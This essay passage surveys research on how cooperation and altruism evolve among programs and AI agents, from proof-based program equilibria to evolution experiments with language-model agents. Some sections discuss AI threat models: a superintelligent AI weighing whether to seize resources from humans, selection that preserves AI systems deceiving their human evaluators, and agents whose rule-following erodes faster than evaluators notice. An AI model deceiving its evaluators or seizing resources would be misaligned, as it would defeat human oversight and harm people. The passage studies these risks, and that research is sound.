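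A program could instead run the other program to see what it would do. But if the other does the same, neither ever finishes. The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this by cooperating with a small probability without running the other program, and otherwise running it and copying its choice. The chain of programs running programs then eventually ends. *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* shows that programs of this kind cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share random numbers.

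Barasz and colleagues use proof instead. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When two FairBots meet, it might seem that each needs the other to go first. They cooperate nonetheless, for the following reasons:

1. A proof that both cooperate would include a proof that each one does.
2. Each FairBot would find the part about the other, and so would cooperate.
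3. Their code therefore establishes that if "both cooperate" is provable, then it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system of arithmetic that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself.
5. So there is a proof that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds it, given enough time, and cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as arithmetic does not prove falsehoods.

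Barasz and colleagues still see a flaw in FairBot. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. They prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits unconditional cooperators. To defend this exploitation, they argue that someone whose cold virus could have made them sicker but didn't has no obligation to go outside and infect more people in return.

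Readable code therefore protects agents that help only if others do the same, but not agents that help everyone, because others can see that exploiting them is safe. Both programs also do better by cooperating than they would by defecting, so their cooperation is mutual benefit rather than altruism.

An agent's code is a more precise guide to its behavior than the visible preferences that allowed concern for others to spread in the previous section, but only if the code it shows is the code it runs. Barasz and colleagues say that their results do not yet show that intelligent agents will cooperate, because the setup assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may need impossibly long computations. It is also hard to predict what a large neural network will do from its weights.

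### Labels, fakes and handshakes

Agents can decide whom to help by checking a label, which takes much less computing than proving a theorem. *Tags and the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Environments*, by Spector, Klein and Perry, describes a 2001 model by Riolo and colleagues. Each agent had a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and gave energy to agents whose tags were close enough to its own. Helping became common without memory, repeated meetings or any knowledge of kinship. But helping was the only way to get ahead, and recipients gained ten times what donors gave up.

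Spector and colleagues tried a harder case. Evolving programs controlled simulated agents that flew around looking for food, and recipients gained only as much energy as donors lost. Each agent's program also set its colour, which served as a tag. On average, 12.1% of agents shared food when they could not tell each other apart, 21.0% when they could recognise each other by colour, and 27.3% when they could compare programs. These figures count any agent that shared even once, so they don't measure how much food was shared. Spector and colleagues suggest colour worked as a rough sign of genetic similarity.

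Fakes can destroy this signal. If blue agents help each other, a blue agent that gives no help does better than the rest, so its descendants spread until being blue no longer indicates helpfulness. Helpers with a new colour may then do well until fakes of that colour appear. Copying a label is especially easy in software. A digital signature with a secret key would exclude agents without the key, but not a mutated descendant that had inherited it and stopped helping.

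A test of behaviour is harder to fake. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) studied 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pitting them against each other two at a time in populations of up to 14 players. At each step, a player with a high total payoff was more likely to be copied, and the copy replaced a player chosen at random. This continued until only one strategy was left.

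Three of the strategies were small sets of rules that Knight and colleagues had bred to take over a population when starting with half of it. Two of these evolved a handshake that nobody had programmed, an opening sequence of moves that identifies others of the same kind. One cooperates twice and then defects, and if its opponent makes the same three moves, it cooperates from then on. The third strategy, which evolved in games with occasional errors, has no handshake, perhaps because a single error can spoil one.

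A mimic could learn the opening moves, but this strategy retaliates if the opponent defects later. With the payoffs above, a mimic that defected straight after the handshake would get 5 once instead of 3, and then typically 1 per round instead of 3, so it would lose heavily over a 200-round match. In a single meeting, though, its opponent would have no chance to retaliate.

The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes, which are opening moves that let similar strategies recognize each other. The best invaders had been trained earlier to earn high payoffs against many opponents, and they generally cooperated until the other player defected. Recognition therefore made cooperation harder to displace, but it also restricted cooperation. One of the two handshaking strategies defected against nearly every strategy without a similar opening, however cooperative that strategy was.

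### When neighbours compete for the same processor

Every program on a computer uses memory and processor time that another could have used. If the total is fixed, helping one relative may take resources from other relatives.

In the earlier comparison of kin and group selection, one group of ten agents had nine helpers and the other had one. The overall share of helpers rose from 50% to 57% because the first group left more offspring. Now suppose each group lives on its own machine, which has room for exactly ten programs in every generation. The first group's 38 offspring compete for ten places on one machine, and the second group's 22 compete for ten places on the other. On both machines, each non-helper has more offspring than each helper, so the share of non-helpers rises. The overall share of helpers falls to about 46%, although relatedness and the effects of helping are the same as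 before.

In less extreme cases, some offspring move away and others stay. *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) considers populations whose members stay near their birthplace. Their neighbours are therefore relatives, which favours helping, but also competitors, which works against it. In a simulation that Taylor analysed, the two effects appeared to balance exactly.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a helper gives up one offspring so that a neighbour has three more, and relatedness is ½. If there is room for everyone, helping spreads, since half of 3 is more than 1. But if the neighbourhood is full, the two additional offspring displace two others. If those are as closely related to the helper as the neighbour's offspring are, this loss counts as ½ × 2 = 1. The total effect is −1 + 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, so selection opposes helping. Using the earlier symbols, where *c* is what the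 helper gives up, *b* is what the neighbour gains and *r* is relatedness, the total is

−*c* + *rb* − *r*(*b* − *c*) = −*c*(1 − *r*)

The benefit has disappeared from the result. Even if the neighbour had 30 more offspring instead of three, the total would still be −0.5.

Taylor (1992) recalls that W. D. Hamilton expected altruism to spread more slowly if each group received a "standard-sized pool of reproductive potential". A fixed quota of processor time on each machine is very nearly such a pool. According to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), Hamilton's rule still gives the right answer if one measures relatedness against local competitors instead of the whole population. By that measure, identical programs that fill a machine count as unrelated to one another.

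Relatedness again favours helping if the help brings in more resources. A group of programs that works well together might earn enough to rent a second machine, and its members' offspring would then take places from other groups instead of from each other. Shulman's emulations are in this position because their sacrifices let their lineage outbid others for hardware. Similarly, the food-sharing robots helped their neighbours but competed with the whole population. Dividing computing time among groups according to their results would therefore encourage more helping within groups than giving every group a fixed quota.

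Local competition can also favour spite. Suppose a machine has room for 20 programs and holds ten copies of A and ten of B. One copy of A destroys itself and three copies of B, leaving nine copies of A and seven of B. If the survivors fill the four empty places in proportion to their numbers, there will be 11.25 copies of A and 8.75 of B on average, so A's lineage gains even though the attacker leaves no descendants. If the empty places had gone to programs from a large population where A was rare, A would have lost a copy and gained almost nothing. Selection favours this kind of spite only if the victims are less likely than the average competitor to carry the attacker's variant, and if the attacker's relatives get enough of the space the victims free.

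*Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) lists the red fire ant, a parasitic wasp and certain bacteria as examples of organisms that behave spitefully. Its model suggests that recognition can make spite more common. In the model, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A spiteful player offers little but demands a lot, which often leaves both with nothing. Some players also adjust their offers and demands to treat their own type better than the other type. When the adjustment was less than a fifth of the sum, stronger selection made spite rarer. Above that level, spite jumped and became the dominant behaviour. Recognising their own kind helps cooperators find each other, but it can also lead agents to harm everyone else.

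## What changes when abilities grow quickly?

A program that improves quickly may become much stronger than the agents it used to cooperate with and stop cooperating because it no longer gains from it, even if its goals never change. Its design may also change so much that later versions no longer share its willingness to help, even if all the agents stay equally strong.

### When retaliation stops hurting

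Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect for ever. Call the payoff for defecting against a cooperator *T*, the payoff when both cooperate *R*, the payoff when both defect *P*, and the chance of another round *w*. A player who always cooperates expects *R*/(1 − *w*) in total. A player who defects gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, or *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good if

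*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, *w* must be at least 0.5, which means an average of at least two rounds. A cheat gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each later round.

Suppose one player becomes better at managing alone, and gets 2.8 per round instead of 1 when cooperation breaks down. It still gains 2 by cheating, but it loses only 0.2 in each later round. For this player the threshold rises to about 0.91, or an average of 11 rounds. Once it can get 3 alone, retaliation no longer harms it, so no number of future rounds gives it a reason to cooperate. The weaker player's threshold is still 0.5, but it has no reason to cooperate with a partner it expects to defect.

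Rapid growth in abilities can end cooperation even before one player outgrows the other. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round, but also a 50% chance each round that one player stops needing the other. Cooperation then has only a 45% chance of lasting another round, so both players do better by cheating now. If the chance that one player outgrows the other is 5% per round instead, cooperation has about an 86% chance of lasting another round, and the players can sustain it.

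All of this assumes that the players care only about their own payoffs. If an agent also gives weight to its partner's payoff, as in the model by Albarracin and colleagues, and that weight is more than 0.4, it will cooperate with a cooperator even in a single round, so its partner does not need to be able to retaliate. The important question is then whether this concern lasts as agents improve.

### Partners with unequal resources

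Unequal resources can also prevent cooperation. Suppose two partners pool their money, the pool grows by half, and they divide it equally. If they start with 5 each, they get 7.50 each. If one starts with 8 and the other with 2, they still get 7.50 each, so the richer partner loses 0.50 and has no reason to take part, however often they meet.

In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Oliver Hauser and colleagues found that extreme inequality prevents cooperation in repeated games of this kind, but that some inequality can help if one partner is more productive. For example, suppose one partner's contributions grow by 90% and the other's by 10%, and there is a 40% chance of another round. If they have 5 each, the less productive partner does better by keeping its money. If the more productive partner has 6 and the other has 4, both do better by contributing, because the less productive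 partner now has less to gain by keeping its money and more to lose. But once the more productive partner has over 4.4 times as much as the other, it does better by keeping everything.

Hauser and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. Groups did best when the more productive members started with more money, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive members started with more.

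An AI that was richer and more productive than its human partners could therefore have reason to cooperate with them for a while. But its advantage would have to stay within limits, which is unlikely if its abilities grow quickly.

### Would a more intelligent agent be kinder?

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examined three ways intelligence might lead an AI to treat humans well. It might do so for what it gets in return, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that none of these is likely to be enough unless people deliberately design the AI to be benevolent.

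An intelligent agent has reasons to treat others well when they can reward or punish it. But according to LessWrong's *Benevolence*, an article that Joshua Fox helped edit, these reasons apply to an AI only while humans are roughly as powerful as it is. Human rewards and punishments would matter little to a much more intelligent AI. In terms of the retaliation threshold, *P* would be close to or above *R*.

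A kind disposition might not last in an AI that could rewrite itself. Real concern for others can benefit an agent when they can see it, so the AI might adopt such a disposition while it was weak and remove it later. Whether it would do so depends on whether the disposition includes a wish to stay kind. An agent that really cared about humans would see that removing its concern would be bad for them, so it would have a reason to keep it.

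The same reasoning explains why an indifferent AI probably wouldn't come to value human welfare for its own sake. According to LessWrong, replacing one's goals generally makes the original goals harder to achieve. An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible will prove fewer if it starts to care about people who want the electricity it uses. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, similarly expects a superintelligent system to keep goals that are bad for humanity once it has them, however good it is at moral judgement. Dung also rejects the objection that objective moral facts exist and would motivate anyone who recognised them.

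Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, agrees that people should engineer benevolence into AI instead of counting on it, but disputes some of the reasoning in a talk by Fox. Fox had used people's treatment of horses to show what happens to the weak when the strong gain nothing from being kind to them. Cannon replies that the animal rights movement has grown in influence even though animals cannot reward it. Cannon also doubts that a superintelligent AI would have one inflexible goal, because people and even existing programs have competing goals that respond to context.

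*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related objection about language models. They learn from texts that express many different human values, and their answers to different prompts can imply inconsistent values, so it is hard to describe such a model as maximising any single thing.

These objections make it less certain that an AI would keep a harmful goal, but they don't make kindness likely, since an agent with many competing values could also become crueller as its circumstances changed. The people who campaign for animals already had a capacity for sympathy, which an AI might lack. Fox and Shulman claim only that intelligence does not make agents kind, not that intelligent agents must be unkind.

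### Could trade or rivalry protect the weak?

One reply is that the strong can gain from trading with the weak. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or run 100 laboratory tests in an hour, while a person can write one report or run five tests. The AI is better at both tasks, but both sides gain if it gives the person half a report for each test. The person gets 2.5 reports for an hour's work instead of one. The AI gets five tests for 2.5 reports, when running them itself would take the time it needs to write five.

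In the example, the AI does better by trading with the person than by ignoring them. It might do better still by taking the person's land and electricity and using them to run another copy of itself. Similarly, after farmers bought tractors, horses could still pull ploughs, but most farmers preferred to use the pasture for something else.

Taking resources by force can also fail. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers how people might narrow the gap between what an AI could gain from successful aggression and what it gets by cooperating. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of winning 100 units of a resource and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing, while cooperation brings 10 units for certain. An AI that always wants more does better by attacking, which brings 20 units on average. But if it has no use for more than 12 units, cooperation guarantees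 83% of what it wants, while an attack has only a 20% chance of providing all of it. If people cannot make reliably safe systems, Shulman suggests building ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy. This protection weakens as the AI grows stronger, because attacking becomes the better choice once its chance of success exceeds 83%.

Another reply is that many AIs of similar strength might restrain one another, as coalitions of foragers restrained bullies. This would give each AI a reason to respect the others, but it would protect humans only if some AIs were willing to retaliate on humans' behalf. In 1884 and 1885, European powers of comparable strength met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African rulers took part. Rules that AIs made to avoid fighting each other could be just as bad for humans, unless the AIs had some reason to include humans in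 them.

Rapid growth also makes it harder for AIs to stay equally capable. If AIs double in ability every two years, one with a six-month lead is about 19% more capable than its rivals. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable.

### AIs that design their successors

Even if an AI is kind, the next version may not be. Harris models AI programs that design their own successors. Humans decide how much computing power each program's successors get, but not which successors it proposes. This amount of computing power is the program's fitness. Mutations in DNA are mostly small, and later mutations can reverse them. But a program that designs its successor can change almost everything at once, so Harris represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree in which no lineage returns to an earlier design.

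Fitness can fall in this model if each program proposes only one successor, slightly worse than itself, because humans then have nothing better to choose. A program's success therefore depends on what its descendants are like as well as on its own fitness. Suppose program A has three successors, but each of its descendants has only one. Program B has one successor, but each of its descendants has two. B's descendants will eventually outnumber A's.

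| Generation | Descendants of A | Descendants of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 |

Harris uses the term "lineage exponent" for the long-run average factor by which a lineage multiplies each generation. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. The average is geometric, so a lineage that alternates between multiplying by 4 and by 1 has an exponent of 2, not 2.5. Any lineage whose exponent is below the highest eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

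In the same way, helpfulness can disappear even when it is an advantage. Suppose 100 helpful programs design an average of 1.2 successors each, and 100 unhelpful ones design 1 each. If every successor kept its designer's disposition, the helpful share would rise from 50% to about 55%. But if one in five of the helpful programs' successors is unhelpful, and unhelpful programs never produce helpful ones, only 96 of the 220 successors are helpful, or about 44%. In the Price equation, the mutation term then outweighs the selection term. The mutation term can be large in every generation when programs redesign each other extensively.

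Harris proves that fitness does rise under a condition called locking. Every program must have some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies like itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest level that any lineage can reach, and locked copies take over the population. They preserve good designs while other programs produce new ones. Without an upper limit, a new program can be so successful that its descendants far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even if many of those descendants are failures.

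Locking could therefore preserve a helpful disposition exactly, but only in programs that are also among the fittest. An unhelpful program with higher fitness would also produce locked copies, and those copies would take over the population.

### When selection rewards deception

Locking can also preserve deception. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving their human evaluators. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3. The highest possible fitness is then 13, which requires the maximum of both. If locking holds, the population approaches both maximums.

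This result assumes that the parts add up, so deceiving people takes nothing away from capability, and that they evolve independently. If evaluators caught many deceivers and shut them down, deception might lower fitness instead. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests rather than human judgement. Programs might still cheat the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators.

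*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* shows that agents that improve faster can also reach the wrong behaviour sooner. The agents generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the evaluation has the wrong target, trying more variants only speeds up the move towards the wrong behaviour, while measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the agents, but this may be slow.

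Harris's programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to each other's behaviour. Each program's fitness depends only on its own design, so no program can gain from another's help or lose by giving it. The model therefore can't show whether altruism would evolve, but it is useful for the narrower question of whether an existing trait would survive repeated redesign.

### Learning good conduct and losing it

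Brennan and colleagues study a disposition that agents acquire from experience and pass on to their copies. In the example from the previous section, the environment rewards a task 80% of the time and a rule of conduct 20%. If each rewarded copy makes two new ones and the others make none, a lineage that divides its copies 80 to 20 between the task and the rule grows by about 21% per generation in the long run. A lineage that divides them equally does not grow, and one that divides them 95 to 5 grows by about 5%.

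The 80/20 lineage does best only because all its copies face the same luck. If a separate customer rewarded each copy independently, the lineage would grow fastest by always choosing the task. So some copies follow the rule because this protects the lineage against a bad generation, and they don't need to care about whoever the rule protects.

The agents don't know the percentages in advance, but they can learn them by counting. If the environment has rewarded the task *k* of the *n* times a situation arose, an agent that begins with no preference chooses the task with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After being rewarded for following the rule all 100 times, it breaks the rule about 1% of the time. When the rewards reflect human judgement, Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization.

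They contrast an agent that counts rewards with one that gives the task and the rule fixed weights. An assistant that weighed a request's urgency against a document's sensitivity would share even a document that nobody should ever share, if the request were urgent enough. An agent that counts rewards does not respond to urgency this way, because it considers only how often sharing was right in that situation.

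But later experience can undo what agents have learned. For example, developers might move the socialized agents to a test environment where an automated scorer rewards only completed tasks. Brennan and colleagues calculated how long good conduct would last if an evaluator checked one copy each time the situation arose.

| Earlier occasions that rewarded the rule | Task-only occasions before half the copies break it | Task-only occasions before the evaluator has probably seen a violation |
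|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Any large number, if the agent forgets | 7 | 5 |

The agent in the last row moves a tenth of the way towards whatever the environment has just rewarded, so its older experience soon stops mattering. If agents that remember everything have a hundred times as much good experience, half of them take a hundred times as long to break the rule, but the first observed violation takes less than ten times as long. Violations appear even sooner with many copies. An evaluator watching 100 copies at once would probably see one by the fourth occasion, even if 1,000 earlier occasions had rewarded following the rule.

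Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, first with human-like rewards and then with task-only rewards, and looked at situations in which the human-like rewards had never favoured the task. One network predicted which action the environment would reward and kept training on its whole history. It broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 task-only occasions per situation. Similar networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four such occasions.

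A built-in ban on a task would not erode, but it can be wrong. If humans want the task done on 5% of occasions, a lineage in which every copy refuses lasts 20 occasions on average. It ends the first time the environment rewards the task, because no copy reproduces.

The model leaves out interaction between agents. The copies' actions don't affect which action the environment rewards, so the copies cannot help, exploit or punish each other. They also cannot manipulate the evaluator. Agents learn whatever the environment rewards, so they could learn a bad rule. The results about forgetting could apply to a habit of helping, but only if other agents did not change the reward for helping.

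### Helping those one depends on

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) adds interactions between AIs and the humans who maintain them. Copies of an AI share weights and computers, so they may all fail together. If humans prefer to restore AIs that have helped them, helping improves an AI's chance of surviving such a failure.

This insurance depends on the AIs' abilities. In a simplified version, selfish AIs double in a normal year and helpful ones multiply by 1.8. In one year out of five, a shared failure destroys most of them, and humans restore 90% of the helpful ones but only 10% of the selfish ones. Over the long run, the helpful AIs multiply by about 1.57 a year and the selfish ones by 1.10, so selection favours helping. If selfish AIs learn to restore 80% of their own copies, they multiply by about 1.67 a year and overtake the helpful ones, even though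 humans are as grateful as before.

Lo and Zhao find two other ways this arrangement can fail. A growing number of AIs may have to share a limited amount of human help, so each gains less by earning it. Humans may also stop checking which AIs deserve help, since checking takes effort and people benefit from it even if they leave it to others. Selection may still favour some helping, but too little for humans to survive. However, if AIs cannot restore themselves at all, harming humans also leaves the AIs more exposed to the next failure. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, this prevents the AIs from driving the human population to zero.

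## What happens when language-model agents are put under selection?

Before any selection, a language-model agent can describe tit-for-tat, discuss fairness and guess how a partner will react to being cheated. Under selection, cooperation among these agents has grown in some experiments and collapsed in others, depending on the model and the rules of the game. It is harder to tell how much of the cooperation came from selection and how much from the human writing the models learned from.

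### What the agents inherit

The model's weights stay fixed in all of these experiments. In some, a new agent inherits either a rewritten copy of a successful agent's system prompt or the winners' strategies, which it uses to write its own. In others, no text changes. The experimenters start with several types of agent, such as aggressive and cooperative ones, and the more successful types make up a growing share of the population.

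If only the shares of each type change, selection can't produce any type that the experimenters didn't include at the start. If a language model rewrites the text of the strategies, new behaviour can appear, but the changes aren't random, unlike those in the robots' genomes. The model may tend to make strategies more generous regardless of what happened to the agents that used them, a tendency called mutation bias. Cooperation would then rise even if agents survived at random.

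### A donor game over ten generations

Several later studies build on an experiment in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units of a resource each. In each of twelve rounds, they are paired at random, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. The agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units if everyone always gave everything, and 10 if nobody gave anything.

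No two agents meet more than once, so they can't return favours directly. But a donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round. It also sees what share the agent that received that gift had given in the round before, and so on, up to three steps back. This makes indirect reciprocity possible. After the last round, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own strategies, and join them for the next generation.

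Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times with each of three models. Over ten generations, average wealth rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly in every run with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation grew in only three of the five runs. The first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs some minimum level of initial generosity for cooperation to grow, though five runs are too few to establish this.

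In another version, donors could also punish the recipient by spending resources to take away twice as much from them. Claude agents ended up richer, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

The six richest agents survive, however rich the group is as a whole. This kind of selection therefore favours generosity only if the more generous agents end up richer than the less generous ones in the same group, for example because others reward them. Selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run, but in only two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

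Mutation bias could also have produced much of the change. Suppose the twelve agents give away 50% on average, the six survivors give 52%, and the six new agents, after reading the survivors' strategies, give 60%. The average rises from 50% to 56%. Selection contributed 2 points and the new agents' strategies contributed 4, which are the selection term and the mutation term in the Price equation.

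Vallinder and Hughes saw signs of such a bias. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The difference between the two models may therefore come partly from how each one edits advice. The experiment had no comparison group with randomly chosen survivors, so it can't separate the effect of this editing from the effect of selection.

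### Cooperative and aggressive strategies

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used Willis and colleagues' method to test four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into short programs. The programs played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds.

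Each population had twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match, an agent drew a random strategy from those written for its attitude. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and the process continued until all twelve agents had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated this 500 times for each of twelve combinations of model and prompt. In some runs, random errors reversed 10% of moves.

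| Starting population | Aggressive takeovers if payoffs made no difference | Aggressive takeovers in the twelve combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, no errors | 33% | 2–27% |
| Equal numbers, with errors | 33% | 14–40% |
| Two thirds aggressive, no errors | 67% | 12–65% |
| Two thirds aggressive, with errors | 67% | 52–77% |

In the first row, the cooperative attitude took over more often than either of the others in ten of the twelve combinations, though sometimes only narrowly. Aggressive strategies did badly because the cooperative ones retaliated. With GPT-5.4 Mini's default prompt, for example, aggressive strategies earned about 1.1 points per round against cooperative ones, which earned 3 against each other.

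Errors removed most of this advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate of aggressive takeovers, 77%, but this was only ten percentage points above what chance would produce from the same starting population.

Asking a model to criticise and improve its own strategies mostly helped the aggressive ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive strategies went from earning 61% as much as cooperative ones to earning 91% as much. When the two types started in equal numbers, the aggressive strategies took over 23% of the time, up from 2%.

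In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) then tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. In the earlier study, a model might have seemed bad at aggression because it was bad at programming, so this time GPT-5.4 Mini turned every strategy into code. The cooperative attitude came first in six of twelve combinations and the neutral attitude in the other six. Many results were close, and with a different converter the cooperative attitude came first in nine.

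With the default prompt, aggressive takeovers ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average was 5% for both the Chinese and the Western models, so the laboratory mattered more than the country. Qwen's aggressive strategies were the most ruthless of the four, since they never cooperated. They also earned the least relative to their cooperative rivals, because those rivals stopped cooperating with them.

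These two studies show that the models can write cooperative strategies that survive competition. But Zúñiga Bolívar asked for cooperative strategies, so the results don't show that selection would have produced any. The results also don't show that newer models always do better. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that when Willis and colleagues simulated hundreds of agents that spread strategies culturally, newer models made outcomes worse for the whole society.

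### The same selection under different rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making cooperation serve each player's own interest. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points in four games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma. When the models played a game only once, the recent ones nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though less often in a game about contributing to a shared pool.

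The researchers then changed the rules in four ways:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. In one version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. A good mediator cooperates for everyone if all players delegate to it, and defects for those who did if anyone refuses.
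- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Contracts can remove the dilemma. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If both players agree that a lone defector will pay the cooperator 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

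Tewolde and colleagues added selection by starting with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increasing the share of any model that earned more than average. This imitates users who keep switching to whichever model does best. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average payoff with equal shares | Average payoff after selection |
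|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection eliminated the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, when the models played only once. With repeated play, mediation or contracts, it eliminated models that failed to cooperate when cooperating would have earned them a higher payoff. No model changed its behaviour in either case. This is good evidence that selection among language models can increase cooperation, but the cooperation was mutually beneficial rather than altruistic. The models' explanations of their choices mostly referred to their own payoffs and to what a rational opponent would do.

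Reputation worked poorly. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, which is the opposite of what indirect reciprocity requires.

Gossip produced much more cooperation in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Agents played a donation game in which no pair met twice and only the recipient saw what the donor did. Without gossip, agents on six of the eight models never gave. When each recipient could publish a comment on the donor, in one of five tones, the share of rounds in which donors gave rose to 60–100%, depending on the model. Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the comments with a 0 or 1 and did not say which was good. A comment can include a judgement as well as a fact, which may help agents agree on what counts as bad behaviour.

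The agents also coped with some abuse. They gave less and less to an agent that never gave. With most models, they ended up better off than a pair of attackers that praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest which models would survive selection, although the study didn't apply it. In games with a known last round, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly refused to give even when gossip was possible. Some ordinary chat models kept giving, although a selfish agent would have gained by stopping. Similarly, *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to follow instructions often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. Reasoning models often gave up long-term cooperation for immediate gain, but several became more reciprocal after a brief reminder to maximise their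 total over all rounds. In a mixed population, selection would tend to remove the models that let others exploit them, as it removed GPT-4o.

### Hunter-gatherers with assigned morals

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a small hunter-gatherer society, mostly with GPT-5-mini. Agents could gather plants, hunt, talk, share food, rob, fight and have offspring. Each agent's prompt gave it one of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents also cared about their families, reciprocal agents cared about those with similar concern for others, and universal agents cared about everyone. Offspring inherited their parent's type exactly.

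Each run began with two agents of each type and lasted up to 80 steps. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at the end. Several types could survive the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
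| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents benefited from the universal agents' early generosity and spent what they saved on their own families. When food was scarce, the other agents avoided the kin-focused agents, and selfish agents sometimes killed each other because they saw each other as dangerous competitors. When agents couldn't see each other's types, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents avoided this mistake because they helped everyone.

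Zhou and colleagues conclude that helping everyone works best when it is hard to judge others. The runs with hidden types fit this conclusion. But when agents had less time to talk, reciprocal agents survived more often than universal ones. Each setting had four runs, so one different outcome could change the order.

The definitions also put selfish agents at a disadvantage. Selfish agents had offspring but did not care for them, and newborns usually needed food from their parents. An agent that fed its own young and exploited everyone else would have counted as kin-focused. As in Zúñiga Bolívar's studies, the agents' morals came from prompts rather than evolution, and the simulation tested which of them survived.

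### A market that the agents knew nothing about

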